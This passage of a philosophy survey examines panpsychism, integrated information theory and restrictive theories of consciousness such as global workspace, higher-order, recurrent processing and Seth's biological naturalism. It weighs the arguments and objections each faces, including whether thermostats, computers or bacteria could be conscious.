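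The most familiar objection compares experience to life. In the nineteenth century many people thought that living things could not arise from lifeless matter, and biochemistry proved them wrong. Strawson replied that the two cases differ once life is considered apart from experience. If a machine copied a child atom by atom, scientists could explain in physical terms how the copy breathed, grew and digested food, but not why it felt anything. His reply is convincing to anyone who accepts that there is a hard problem, but it leaves open whether a future theory might explain how experience arises from matter that has none.

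Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some basic constituents of matter have experience. Strawson noted that charged particles might have it and uncharged ones lack it. He took the last step to panpsychism without proof, saying that he would "bet a lot" against so deep a division in nature.

### Panprotopsychism

Nagel's premises do not require basic matter to have experience. They fit equally well with panprotopsychism, the view that basic matter has properties that are not experiences but yield experience in the right combinations. On its own, this definition would include ordinary physicalists, who also think that experience comes from things without it. Defenders of panprotopsychism therefore add that these properties must go beyond those that physics describes, and that someone who knew all about them in a particular brain could in principle deduce what it is like to have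 that brain.

The most developed version is panqualityism, which the philosopher Sam Coleman defends. On this view, the redness in a visual experience is a quality that can also exist in matter without anyone experiencing it. Some panqualityists add that an organism experiences a quality when that quality plays the right part in its thinking and perception. An electron might then have a quality of the same general sort as redness without having any experience.

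Strawson thought the prefix "proto" hid the problem. If a proto-experiential property is a very simple kind of experience, panpsychism is true. If it is not experience at all, the gap between it and experience remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that an undiscovered vocabulary may cover both experience and its basis. Colin McGinn has argued that human minds may be unable to grasp the real connection between the two.

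Strawson also replied that a common vocabulary would show that nothing new had appeared, and so that experience had been there all along. His own example of water is evidence against this, because water and its molecules have the same general kinds of property, yet the molecules are not liquid. Similarly, experience and its basis could belong to one general kind without the basis having any experience. Neither view explains in detail how human experience comes from its ingredients, but panpsychists can at least give an example of their proposed ingredient.

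### A gap in concepts

Physicalists have another answer to Nagel, which adds no properties to matter. This answer, called the phenomenal concept strategy, distinguishes a thing from the ways people think about it. A person acquires the concept of pain by being in pain, and the concept of a neuron by studying biology. These ways of thinking are so different that nobody can deduce one description from the other, but physicalists who use the strategy hold that both may still pick out a single brain state. Brian McLaughlin has used it against Nagel.

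A physicalist who takes this view can grant that mental states do not follow intelligibly from physical ones, but deny that every property of a whole must be derivable from its parts in this way. The gap would then reflect something about human thought and give no evidence of what electrons are like.

Panpsychists reply that this makes experience an exception. *Contemporary Panpsychism* points out that anyone who uses the strategy can no longer compare experience to liquidity, where the concepts on both sides do connect. Strawson added that he was talking about nature, not about what people can understand. In his view, something about matter must make it suitable for experience, whether or not anyone can discover it. A physicalist can agree and say that matter's physical organisation makes it suitable. The two sides then disagree about whether an identity between a brain process and a feeling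 could be true without being intelligible, and no experiment seems able to settle that.

### What physics leaves out

The second argument begins with the language of physics. Bertrand Russell pointed out in the 1920s that physics describes the world's structure in mathematics without specifying what has that structure. The astronomer Arthur Eddington made the same point, writing that what physicists know about an atom comes from pointer readings on dials, which leave its inner nature unknown. Physicists describe mass, for instance, by saying that massive things attract one another and resist acceleration. This covers what mass does and leaves open what mass is.

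Some philosophers answer that mass is nothing more than what it does. Others, including Russell, have argued that this leads to a regress. People understand flammability because they know what burning is. If burning were only a tendency to cause something else, and that were only a tendency to cause a third thing, and so on, we would never learn what any of these things is. This argument is not decisive, because things might have their natures only through their relations to one another, with no starting point. In *How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Philip Goff (2024) accepts that such a view may be coherent and prefers to compare it with panpsychism on its merits.

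If matter has an inner nature, people seem to know something about it in one case. Assuming dualism is false, a person's experience is part of the nature of their brain. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to suppose that the unknown nature of atoms excludes thought, and then to wonder where thought comes from.

Goff turned this remark into an argument from simplicity:

1. Matter has an inner nature that physics does not describe.
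2. In brains, at least part of that nature is experience.
3. Nobody has direct evidence about the inner nature of any other matter.
4. Without evidence to the contrary, the simplest hypothesis is that all matter has the same kind of nature.
5. So the best hypothesis is that all matter has a nature that involves experience.

He compared the choice with one that physicists faced early in the twentieth century. Einstein's special relativity made the same predictions as an earlier theory by Hendrik Lorentz, which kept the common-sense idea of absolute time. Physicists chose Einstein's theory because it was simpler, even though it was stranger.

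Henry Taylor, in *Is Panpsychism Simple?*, concluded that simplicity and parsimony count against panpsychism. The argument for panpsychism also relies on a biased sample. A person can know matter from the inside only where there is someone to know it, so every case in the sample would involve experience even if all other matter had none. The argument also extends a conclusion about brains to their smallest parts, but introspection reveals at most the nature of a whole brain's activity and gives no information about a single electron within it. Eddington expected the rest of nature to be continuous with his own mind, but did not suppose that it always had "the more specialized attributes of consciousness".

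### Russellian monism and the causes of behaviour

Russellian monism combines these ideas. It holds that physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and that matter's hidden nature explains experience. In the panpsychist version, that nature is experience, so mass and charge are very simple forms of experience. In the panprotopsychist version, that nature is whatever produces experience when combined. Goff notes that Russell's own position in 1927 was not quite panpsychism.

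Russellian monism is attractive largely because it might explain how experience can affect behaviour. Suppose a man touches a hot stove, feels pain and pulls his hand away. Many philosophers believe that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a principle called the causal closure of the physical. If so, nerve signals are enough to move the hand. If the pain is something separate from the signals, as dualists believe, it either does nothing or is a second cause of a movement that would have happened without it. A Russellian monist says that the pain is the inner nature of the brain process that moves the hand, so the movement has only one cause, which a neuroscientist describes from the outside and the man experiences directly.

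Panpsychism is compatible with neuroscientists' results. In *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018), on the blog Conscience and Consciousness, Goff described how three philosophers would interpret the same correlation between a brain state and an experience. A materialist would say that the brain state constitutes the experience, a dualist that it causes the experience, and a panpsychist that the experience is the inner nature of the brain state. Brain research of this kind can therefore neither refute nor confirm panpsychism.

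### Carroll's argument from known physics

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, objected that physics leaves no role for such a hidden nature in how matter behaves. He relied on the Core Theory, which combines the standard account of particles and forces with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is weak. The theory does not cover black holes or the Big Bang, but within its range it specifies how any arrangement of particles will develop, apart from the randomness of quantum measurement, for which it gives exact probabilities. Experiments have confirmed it for exchanges of energy up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10² electronvolts, so the brain is well within that range.

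Carroll argued that if the mental side of matter changes what particles do, its defenders must say exactly how the equations change. If it changes nothing, it cannot explain why people cry at funerals or talk about consciousness. He gave the example of an electron that could be either happy or sad. The number of states an electron can be in affects how often electrons scatter off one another, and experiments rule out extra states. If all electrons were always happy, no experiment could detect it, but their happiness would also have no effect on what they do.

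Goff, in *What physicists get wrong about consciousness*, answered that panpsychism is an interpretation of physics, not a rival to it. William Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, likewise argued against Carroll that matter could have mental aspects without any change to the known laws. Russellian monists say that an electron's charge is itself a form of experience, and that this experience does everything physicists have observed charge to do. They do not add happiness to the electron as a further property alongside charge. On their view, physicists can predict how matter behaves from its structure alone, but something must have that structure.

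Carroll's second alternative is harder to answer. Other metals could carry the trains as well as steel does. Likewise, if something without experience could have filled the same role in the brain, people would have talked about their feelings in exactly the same words without having any. Carroll concluded that introspection would then be unreliable evidence, even though introspection made people want a non-physical account in the first place. Mørch has proposed a view that would avoid this problem, in which experiences bring about their effects because of how they feel. On her view, pain makes a creature try to avoid it, and nothing that felt different, or felt like nothing, could have exactly that power. Russellian monists need something like her proposal if the way an experience feels is to make a difference to its effects.

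### Goff's later proposal

In his 2024 paper, Goff conceded that panpsychism may face the same problems as its rivals. If human experience consists in the experiences of particles, one can imagine those experiences existing without the human one, much as one can imagine a brain without a mind. If human experience instead arises from particle experiences by an extra law of nature, the particles already account for behaviour, and human experience again has no causal role.

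Goff thought that panpsychists were still slightly better off, because they have to get from an electron's experience to a person's, which are the same sort of thing, whereas physicalists have to get from quantities to feelings. Following Mørch, he also suggested that the evidence may show only that physical events have physical causes, not that all those causes are at the level of particles. A conscious state of the whole brain could then be a physical cause in its own right. Carroll argues that, according to the Core Theory, an electron responds only to the fields at its own location and obeys the same equations in a rock as in a brain, so a brain state with causal powers of its own would require new physics.

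Goff's preferred solution avoids this conflict. He supposes that the universe as a whole has experience, which is the inner nature of its physical fields. When certain physical conditions hold somewhere, a new subject comes into being and takes over some of the experience already there. The experience does not change when the subject acquires it, so the fields behave as before and no law of physics is violated.

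The proposal is consistent with known physics, but it needs further laws to determine when a subject appears and which experiences it takes over. Dualists have long relied on such laws. Goff can still say that he needs only one basic kind of property, while dualists need two. But anyone who accepts panpsychism for its simplicity has to take these extra laws into account.

### The moral parody

Zach Blaesi argued in *The moral parody argument against panpsychism* (2022) that the reasoning behind a leading argument for panpsychism would also support "panmoralism", a parallel view about morality. He argued that the problems with panmoralism are a reason to reject that reasoning.

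A parody of this kind could use Nagel's premises. Suppose that people are material, that some of their acts are really wrong, and that no physical description of an act implies that it is wrong. If every property of a whole must follow intelligibly from the properties of its parts, then basic matter, such as electrons, must have moral properties or properties that yield them, which hardly anyone wants to say.

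A panpsychist could reply that nobody can doubt that their own pain exists, but people do doubt that there are moral facts. They could also reply that moral facts follow from facts about experience, such as suffering, so matter needs no moral ingredient of its own. The parody is a serious problem for someone who rejects emergence and believes that moral facts are real and irreducible, because they have to explain why a new kind of fact can appear in one case and not in the other.

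### From conscious matter to conscious systems

Even if one of the arguments succeeds, a thermostat may have no experience of its own, although its particles do. Mørch thinks this is probably true of tables and chairs. Strawson wrote that panpsychism does not require stones or tables to be subjects of experience, and that he did not believe "for a moment" that they are. Goff's 2024 paper also assumes that not all large systems are conscious.

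Panpsychists have sometimes encouraged the reading that ordinary objects have feelings. The blog post *Philosopher thinks panpsychism ("all matter has mind") is probably true* (2017), on Why Evolution Is True, quotes a passage in which Goff says that common sense denies feelings to tables and rocks, and that panpsychists disagree. His next sentence is about electrons and quarks. The critic who wrote the post took Goff to be assuming that no emergent property could distinguish a rock from a mammal. The simplicity argument does not require this assumption, because it concerns only what rocks and mammals are made of.

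Panpsychism does not entail that thermostats are conscious, so someone could consistently give panpsychism a probability of 30% and conscious thermostats a probability of 2%. If panpsychism did entail it, conscious thermostats would have to be at least as probable as panpsychism. Robert Long similarly wrote in his Experience Machines post that credence in panpsychism "shouldn't be a lower bound" on credence in AI consciousness.

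Panpsychism removes one objection to a conscious thermostat, that metal and plastic are the wrong sort of stuff to have feelings. To conclude that every system with inputs and outputs is sentient, a panpsychist must also assume that bits of conscious matter form a single subject whenever they jointly turn inputs into outputs. Neither of the main arguments for panpsychism supports this assumption. The argument from intrinsic nature gives some reason for caution, because it depends on the idea that a description of what a thing does, such as that a thermostat turns a temperature into a signal, leaves out what the thing is.

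## The view that consciousness depends on integrated information

A panpsychist who believes that particles have experience needs a rule for which collections of particles are subjects. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, provides one. Christof Koch later became one of its most prominent advocates. According to IIT, a system is conscious if its parts affect one another in a way that would disappear if they worked separately. Its outward behavior makes no difference. IIT is therefore incompatible with the input–output thesis, although it implies that some systems even simpler than a thermostat have experience.

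### From experience to a measure

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from the existence of experience, not from the brain, and list five properties that they believe every possible experience has:

- It exists for the subject who has it.
- It is specific, in that it is this experience and not some other.
- It is unified, and does not divide into separate experiences.
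- It is definite, with some contents and not others.
- It has a structure, made of parts and the relations between them.

For example, someone who wakes up in a white room sees one scene rather than separate left and right halves, and the scene does not include the wall behind their head.

Integrated information theory then turns each of the five properties it attributes to experience into a requirement on physical systems. For example, a conscious system must affect itself because experience exists for its subject, and it must do so as a whole because experience is unified. Albantakis and colleagues call this step an inference to a good explanation, so a reader could accept all five properties and still reject the requirements. Aaronson was more confident that his toaster is not conscious than that the requirements are correct.

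The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Describe the system as a set of units, each with a few possible states, and give the probability of every next state after every present state.
2. Find the past state and the next state that the system's present state picks out most strongly.
3. Cut the system in every permitted way. A cut divides the units into groups and replaces signals into a group, out of it, or both, with random noise.
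4. Find the cut that does least damage, relative to the number of connections it could sever.
5. Call the loss from that cut φₛ, the system's integrated information.
6. Repeat this for every overlapping set of units. Only the set with the highest φₛ is conscious.

For the next state, the loss is *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the state's probability in the intact system and *q* is its probability after the cut. A similar formula gives the loss for the past state, and the theory uses the smaller of the two. The unit is the "ibit", or intrinsic bit.

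Earlier versions of IIT used Φ for this loss. In IIT 4.0, φₛ determines which set of units is conscious, and Φ measures how much consciousness it has. Φ is a sum over all the irreducible causes and effects within the set and the ways they overlap. The two numbers can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues calculated that six units in a ring, each copying the one before, have a φₛ of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65. Six units with a richer pattern of connections had a Φ of 6,747.

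### A chain and a loop

The smallest useful example has two units, A and B, each either on or off. In a one-way chain, B copies A and nothing in the pair affects A. Noise on the line from A to B would disrupt the copying, but the rules also permit a cut that blocks only signals from B to A. Since B sends no signals to A, this cut changes nothing and φₛ is zero.

If each unit copies the other and both are on, both will certainly be on at the next step. Replacing one of the two lines with noise lowers the probability of that outcome to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit. Replacing both lowers it to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. Every cut loses 1 ibit per line, so the cuts tie. The rule for ties is to use the larger total, which gives the loop a φₛ of 2.

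According to IIT, the chain has no experience as a whole, even though it has an input and an output. The loop would have some experience even if it were cut off from the world and did nothing useful. This directly conflicts with the input–output thesis, which is based only on what passes through a system.

The chain's score depends on the version of the theory. The formula that Aaronson examined in 2014 added the influence in each direction, which gives the chain 1 bit. The loop's score changed too when Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, added a requirement that a system must leave itself more than one possible next state, reasoning that a system with no alternatives cannot make a difference to itself. Under their formula, the perfect loop scores zero. If each unit copies the other correctly 90% of the time, the loop scores about 0.30, compared with about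 1.37 under the 2022 formula.

Even a single unit can pass IIT's test. A unit that keeps its present state with a probability of 0.744, and otherwise switches, has a φₛ of 0.427. Under IIT, a slightly unreliable switch would therefore have a minimal experience if it had no smaller parts.

These changes support one of Aaronson's complaints, which was to ask why the formula kept changing if the basic properties of experience determine what it must be. Under the theory, a two-unit loop has gone from clearly conscious to not conscious at all, while the list of properties has stayed the same. Theories do improve, though, and Mayner and colleagues give a reason for their revision.

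### The exclusion rule

Many overlapping sets of units can have some integrated information, but under the exclusion rule only the set with the most can be conscious. In one three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, the whole network scored 0.13, a pair within it scored 0.17, and one member of that pair scored 0.06 alone. Under this rule, the pair is conscious, but the whole network and the single unit are not.

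This explains why a crowd would not have a mind. The people in it affect one another far less than the parts of each person's brain do, so consciousness occurs in the individual brains instead. It also means that a person's consciousness may belong to only part of the brain, probably towards the back of the cortex, even though the whole brain is highly interconnected.

About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, described what the theory implies if a surgeon could weaken these fibres gradually. At some point, a tiny further change would split one mind into two, because each half would then have more integrated information than the whole.

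The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objected that the exclusion rule makes a system's consciousness depend on things outside it. The conscious pair in the three-unit network would lose its experience if stronger links to the third unit made the whole network score higher than the pair, even if the connections within the pair stayed the same. This seems to contradict the idea that experience exists for its subject alone. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, replied that experience need only be independent of an observer's point of view, and that outside matter may still affect it. Their reply removes the contradiction, but the result is still hard to believe. They also concede that the exclusion rule is the only one of the theory's starting points that is not obvious from introspection.

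Tononi and Koch agree with panpsychists that experience is a fundamental property, like mass, but deny that it is everywhere. A heap of sand has none, because its grains hardly affect one another. Barrett and colleagues instead read IIT as implying that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any time, though nearly all of these systems are tiny and have almost no content. The two readings are compatible in the case of the heap, which can lack experience while things inside each grain have it. Similarly, there could be faint experiences inside the wires of the one-way chain but none in the chain as a whole.

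### Photodiodes, feedforward networks and computers

A photodiode turns light into an electric current. If nothing in the device acts back on the part that detects the light, it is a chain and scores zero under IIT 4.0. Yet Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, names the photodiode as a simple system that IIT counts as conscious, and Aaronson reported that Tononi accepted this for both photodiodes and thermostats. The discrepancy comes partly from the theory's older formula and partly from the wiring, since the 2014 version included a "minimally conscious" photodiode with a second unit that fed signals back to the detector. Brette does not think that counting a photodiode as conscious refutes IIT, because a true theory can be counterintuitive, as relativity is.

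A thermostat on its own is also close to a chain. The heater it controls warms the air it senses, but that loop runs through the room, so the candidate for consciousness would be the thermostat, the heater and the air together.

In a feedforward network, signals pass through layers of units in one direction only. Such a network always has a φₛ of zero, regardless of its size or performance. Individual units inside it may still have a little integrated information.

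Digital computers contain feedback, but supporters of IIT believe that the circuits have too little integration to form one large conscious system. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably divide into many separate parts, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch concluded that even a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". According to the theory, a silicon brain whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do would be conscious.

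This clearly conflicts with functionalism, according to which a perfect simulation of a mind would be a mind. It also removes Tomasik's basis for ranking personal computers above thermostats.

### Aaronson's grid

Aaronson objected that a device can have an enormous amount of integrated information while doing almost nothing. His first example multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a fixed table of numbers, much as a DVD player does when it corrects errors. He calculated that if each number has *p* possible values, Φ on the older definition is (*n*/2) log₂ *p*, half the information the device holds. If *n* were about 10¹⁴, this would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. He had to change the table so that it mixed the numbers less thoroughly to get a definite answer, and he took this need as a sign that the definition was fragile.

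Tononi answered with a 14-page essay in which he accepted the conclusion and extended it. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson recounts that Tononi wrote that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is a simple component that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Aaronson estimated that a grid of *n* gates has a Φ of about √*n*, whereas a single line of gates has a small Φ however long it is. If a human brain had a Φ of one million, a grid of about 10¹² gates would equal it, and a larger grid would be more conscious than the person.

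Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. He also asked readers to consider the experience of staring at a blank wall. It contains many locations, each at some distance and direction from the others, even though it seems empty. He argued that something physical must account for this structure, and that a grid has the right kind of structure to do so. His group has since developed the idea in detail. In a grid, groups of neighbouring units overlap in the same pattern as the regions of a visual field, and parts of the visual cortex are arranged like a grid. Barrett and colleagues consider this an achievement, because no other major theory explains why space feels extended.

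It does not follow that the grid feels anything because, as Aaronson pointed out, seeing a wall is different from being a wall. He added that a rope also looks structured, with points to the left and right of one another, yet under IIT, a line of logic gates has no experience.

Aaronson's main reply was that a measure of consciousness that ranks a grid above a person is probably measuring something else. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would throw it away rather than conclude that physicists had been wrong about heat, because boiling water is one of the things that give "hot" its meaning. Aaronson also accused Tononi of using common sense selectively. Tononi counted it in IIT's favour that integrated information is low in dreamless sleep, but this supports IIT only if the common-sense view that dreamless sleepers are unconscious is correct.

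A defender of IIT could answer that people who wake from dreamless sleep report no experience, while nobody has a report from a grid. The sleepers' reports are some evidence, although they cannot distinguish a sleeper who felt nothing from one who forgot. Aaronson's argument shows that IIT needs very strong support from other cases before anyone should believe that the grid is conscious, though it does not prove that the grid is unconscious.

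Barrett and colleagues conclude that an inactive grid would be only minimally conscious despite its high Φ. Because the grid never changes, its experience would never change either, and would consist of an empty space with no objects, thoughts or sense of time. This makes the result less absurd, but it requires giving up the claim by Albantakis and colleagues that Φ measures how conscious something is. The 2025 revision might also help, since a grid of perfectly reliable gates would score zero. But real gates are not perfectly reliable, and Mayner and colleagues do not discuss the grid.

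### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a different objection in their 2019 paper *The Unfolding Argument*. A recurrent system, in which signals travel in loops, can be "unfolded" into a feedforward one. The designer adds a new copy of each unit for every step in time, and signals pass forward to the next copies instead of looping back. The new system may need far more units, but it can give the same output for every input.

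The argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists learn about a system's consciousness from its behaviour, including what people say about their experiences.
2. For any recurrent system, there could be a feedforward system that behaves in exactly the same way.
3. IIT implies that the recurrent system may be conscious and that the feedforward one is not.
4. No observation of behaviour could show whether this is right.
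5. So IIT is either false or beyond the reach of science.

Supporters of IIT accept the second and third steps. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of three circuits that each count eight coins before opening a tollbooth. All three have three units and go through equivalent sequences of states. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another a Φ of 3.64, while the third has a φₛ of zero and splits into two smaller systems. In their view, these differences follow if consciousness depends on what a system is and not on what it does.

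Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2019 that the objection assumes behaviourism or functionalism. Their reply somewhat weakens the objection's last step, because scientists can compare people's brain activity with their reports, find the structure that accompanies experience, and then apply the result to other systems. Astronomers similarly infer the composition of distant stars from experiments on Earth.

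But the inference from humans is less secure than the one about stars. Every human brain has loops, so human data cannot show whether loops matter in themselves or only as an efficient way to produce human behaviour. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) makes the general point that the process that supposedly causes consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour. This is a problem for every theory that ties consciousness to a system's inner workings, including Searle's view that it requires the causal powers of a brain. The input–output thesis avoids the problem by treating both systems as conscious, but no observation of behaviour could confirm that they are.

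### Tests on human brains

The best-known evidence for IIT comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. In awake people, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. Researchers summarise the difference in a number called the perturbational complexity index, which doctors have also used to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues credit IIT with inspiring the index, but note that the results also fit other theories. The index does not estimate Φ, and nobody has shown mathematically how the two are related in a brain.

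*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports a more direct test. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on what each theory predicts. Integrated information theory's rival was global neuronal workspace theory, on which a person becomes conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces and objects, for different lengths of time. They recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography or electrodes inside the skull.

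Supporters of IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry information about an image and stay synchronised with one another for as long as the image was visible. Supporters of the workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

The results matched only some of each theory's predictions. Some areas at the back of the brain responded for as long as the image lasted, as IIT predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation. They found information about the images in part of the frontal cortex, which fit the workspace theory, but the second burst was generally missing and the frontal areas did not carry information about every feature of the images.

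The missing synchronisation is the more serious failure for IIT, because the theory identifies consciousness with the way connected units affect one another. Still, the experiment tested predictions about where and when activity occurs in human brains. Nobody calculated φₛ, and even if all the predictions had been confirmed, that would not have shown that a grid is conscious or that a feedforward network is not.

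### The dispute over whether IIT is science

The same project had already caused a public quarrel in 2023, when its first results came out. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) reports that the neuroscientist Steve Fleming criticised how the science media had presented them. That September, 124 researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained that journalists had described IIT as a leading, well-tested theory when the experiments had not tested its central claims.

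The dispute continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, a group of critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" defended the charge that integrated information theory is unscientific. They objected, among other things, to its panpsychist implications and to the risk that people would ascribe moral status too widely. Tononi and colleagues replied that the dispute was between two paradigms, one that starts from what brains do and one that starts from experience. Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth urged both sides to stop labelling each other in a separate comment.

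"Pseudoscience" is too strong a word for IIT, because its supporters committed in advance to predictions about the brain, and one of the most important failed. But the critics are right that the theory's claims about grids, computers and photodiodes go far beyond anything these experiments could check. Closer to Truth's *critiques of integrated information theory* compares IIT with the multiverse in cosmology, which faces similar criticism, but notes that the multiverse has more independent support.

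In their 2026 assessment, Barrett and colleagues stressed a more basic problem, which Barrett and Pedro Mediano had pointed out in 2019. The formulas require that a system's next state depend only on its present state, however one divides the system into units. Brains, as scientists normally divide them, do not meet this condition because their earlier states also affect the next one, so the formulas give no answer. Researchers have therefore calculated φₛ and Φ only for small idealised models, not for any real brain, computer or thermostat. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can repair the formulas and make them compatible with fundamental physics, which describes continuous fields rather than separate units that change state in steps.

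## Theories that restrict consciousness to brains, organisms or complex minds

Most scientific theories of consciousness attribute it to fewer systems than integrated information theory does. Researchers usually build these theories by comparing conscious with unconscious processing in people. In one masking experiment, a screen briefly shows one arrow and then another, and people say which way the second one points. If the gap between the arrows is short enough, people do not see the first one, but they still answer faster when it points the same way as the second. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) reviewed 13 theories in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* and asked whether they could explain cases like this.

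Masking is evidence against the input–output thesis, because the first arrow affects a person's response without the person experiencing it. A defender of the thesis could say that some small part of the brain experiences the arrow, but the person's reports don't support this.

The main restrictive views imply different answers about whether a thermostat, a bacterium or a snail is conscious. Most of these answers are inferences from a view's criterion, not statements by its defenders.

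| View | What consciousness requires | Thermostat | Bacterium | Snail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Information that spreads widely within the system | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Higher-order theories | A representation of one's own mental state | No | No | Probably not |
| Recurrent processing theory | Signals that return to earlier stages of perception | No | No, if the signals must be neural | Probably yes |
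| Biological naturalism | Life, and perhaps more | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| All and only living things are sentient | Life | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illusionism | Nothing has experience as philosophers define it | No | No | No |

### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed a version of it for the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, most of them unconsciously. They compete, and the winner's information becomes conscious by spreading through a central network to the rest of the brain.

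The theory's main strength is that one mechanism explains several findings. Activity spreads further across the cortex when people see a masked image than when they miss it. Workspace theorists have similarly explained the difference between waking and sleep, and why people often miss the second of two images that appear in quick succession.

A thermostat has one sensor, one switch and no competing processes, so a workspace would have nothing to connect. A snail has a nervous system and can do several things, but whether it has a workspace is unclear, because global workspace theory does not specify how many processes must compete or how widely information must spread.

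The theory also does not require neurons. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls it probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness and notes that Dehaene and two co-authors argued in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes.

### Higher-order theories

On the higher-order view, a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. Chalmers doubted this view, but it explains masking simply, because people represent themselves as seeing the second arrow but not the first. It also fits the common thought that a state cannot be conscious if the person is completely unaware of it.

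Even if a thermostat represents the temperature, it does not represent itself as doing so. A snail would count as conscious only if very simple self-monitoring were enough. Defenders of higher-order theories disagree about whether it is, and one version assigns the self-monitoring to parts of the prefrontal cortex, which snails do not have.

### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires much less for consciousness. When light reaches the eye, signals first travel forward through the visual areas of the brain. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, and Lamme holds that visual experience begins at this point. *Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) cites evidence that people lose conscious perception when these returning signals are suppressed.

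An animal can meet this condition without language or any idea of itself. A snail may well be conscious, since its nervous system contains loops. A thermostat's only loop runs through the air in the room. Bacteria regulate themselves through chemical feedback, so the theory would exclude them only if the loops have to consist of neurons. The unfolding argument applies here too, because a network without loops could produce the same behaviour.

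### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. His strongest argument starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess by comparing it with the signals that arrive. Seth holds that people perceive the brain's best guess.

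The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control them. When someone stands up, for example, blood pressure has to rise briefly to prevent fainting. Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on these predictions. That would explain why they feel good or bad, while vision mostly presents objects in space.

Seth extends the argument from the body to its cells. Neurons have to keep themselves alive, and some of their firing may serve to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. If their role in thought depends on how they stay alive, a different material might not be able to replace them. A living cell also continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, whereas a computer turns inputs into outputs without producing itself.

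He connects self-maintenance to perception through the free energy principle. To survive, an organism must stay within a narrow range of states, so it must avoid sensory signals that would be very unlikely for a creature of its kind. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of a signal *s* under the organism's model of the world, the signal's "surprisal" is −log *p*(*s*). The organism cannot measure its long-run average surprisal directly, but it can reduce a quantity called variational free energy, *F*, which is never smaller than the surprisal:

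*F* ≥ −log *p*(*s*)

Under certain assumptions, *F* amounts to prediction error. Seth argues that similar mathematics describes metabolism, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute what this similarity means.

Both organisms and thermostats compare a signal with a target and act to reduce the difference, so reducing error is not enough to distinguish them. The distinction has to come from self-production, since a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees but does nothing to repair itself. This is the least certain part of Seth's argument. He gives good reasons to think that human experience is closely tied to keeping a body alive, but these do not show that experience is impossible without life. Seth says it is easier to defend the claim that life helps us understand consciousness than the claim that consciousness depends on life. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious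 artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* makes a related complaint, that it is often unclear which of his considerations the argument depends on.

Seth suggests that some living things may not need to combine signals from the body and the surroundings to survive. If so, a snail would be a better candidate for consciousness than a bacterium, though Seth does not say which living things are conscious.

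### Sentience in all living things

The biologist Ernst Haeckel used the name "biopsychism" in 1892 for the view that all organisms are sentient. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), the philosopher Evan Thompson examined this view but set aside the stronger claim that *only* organisms are sentient. He uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for feelings, which may be pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral.

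A swimming bacterium keeps going straight while the concentration of a nutrient rises. If the concentration falls, it tumbles at random until it finds a better direction. The nutrient is good for the bacterium because it helps the bacterium survive, whereas a thermostat's target temperature matters only to the person who sets it.

The argument that all organisms feel runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism produces itself and regulates itself so as to stay alive.
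2. It therefore responds to things as good or bad for it.
3. Responding in this way requires feeling attracted or repelled.
4. So every organism has feelings.

Thompson thinks step 3 is the weak point. Biologists can apparently explain how a bacterium finds food without supposing that it feels anything. He also points out that immune systems and insect colonies seem to maintain themselves and respond to threats, but hardly anyone regards them as sentient individuals.

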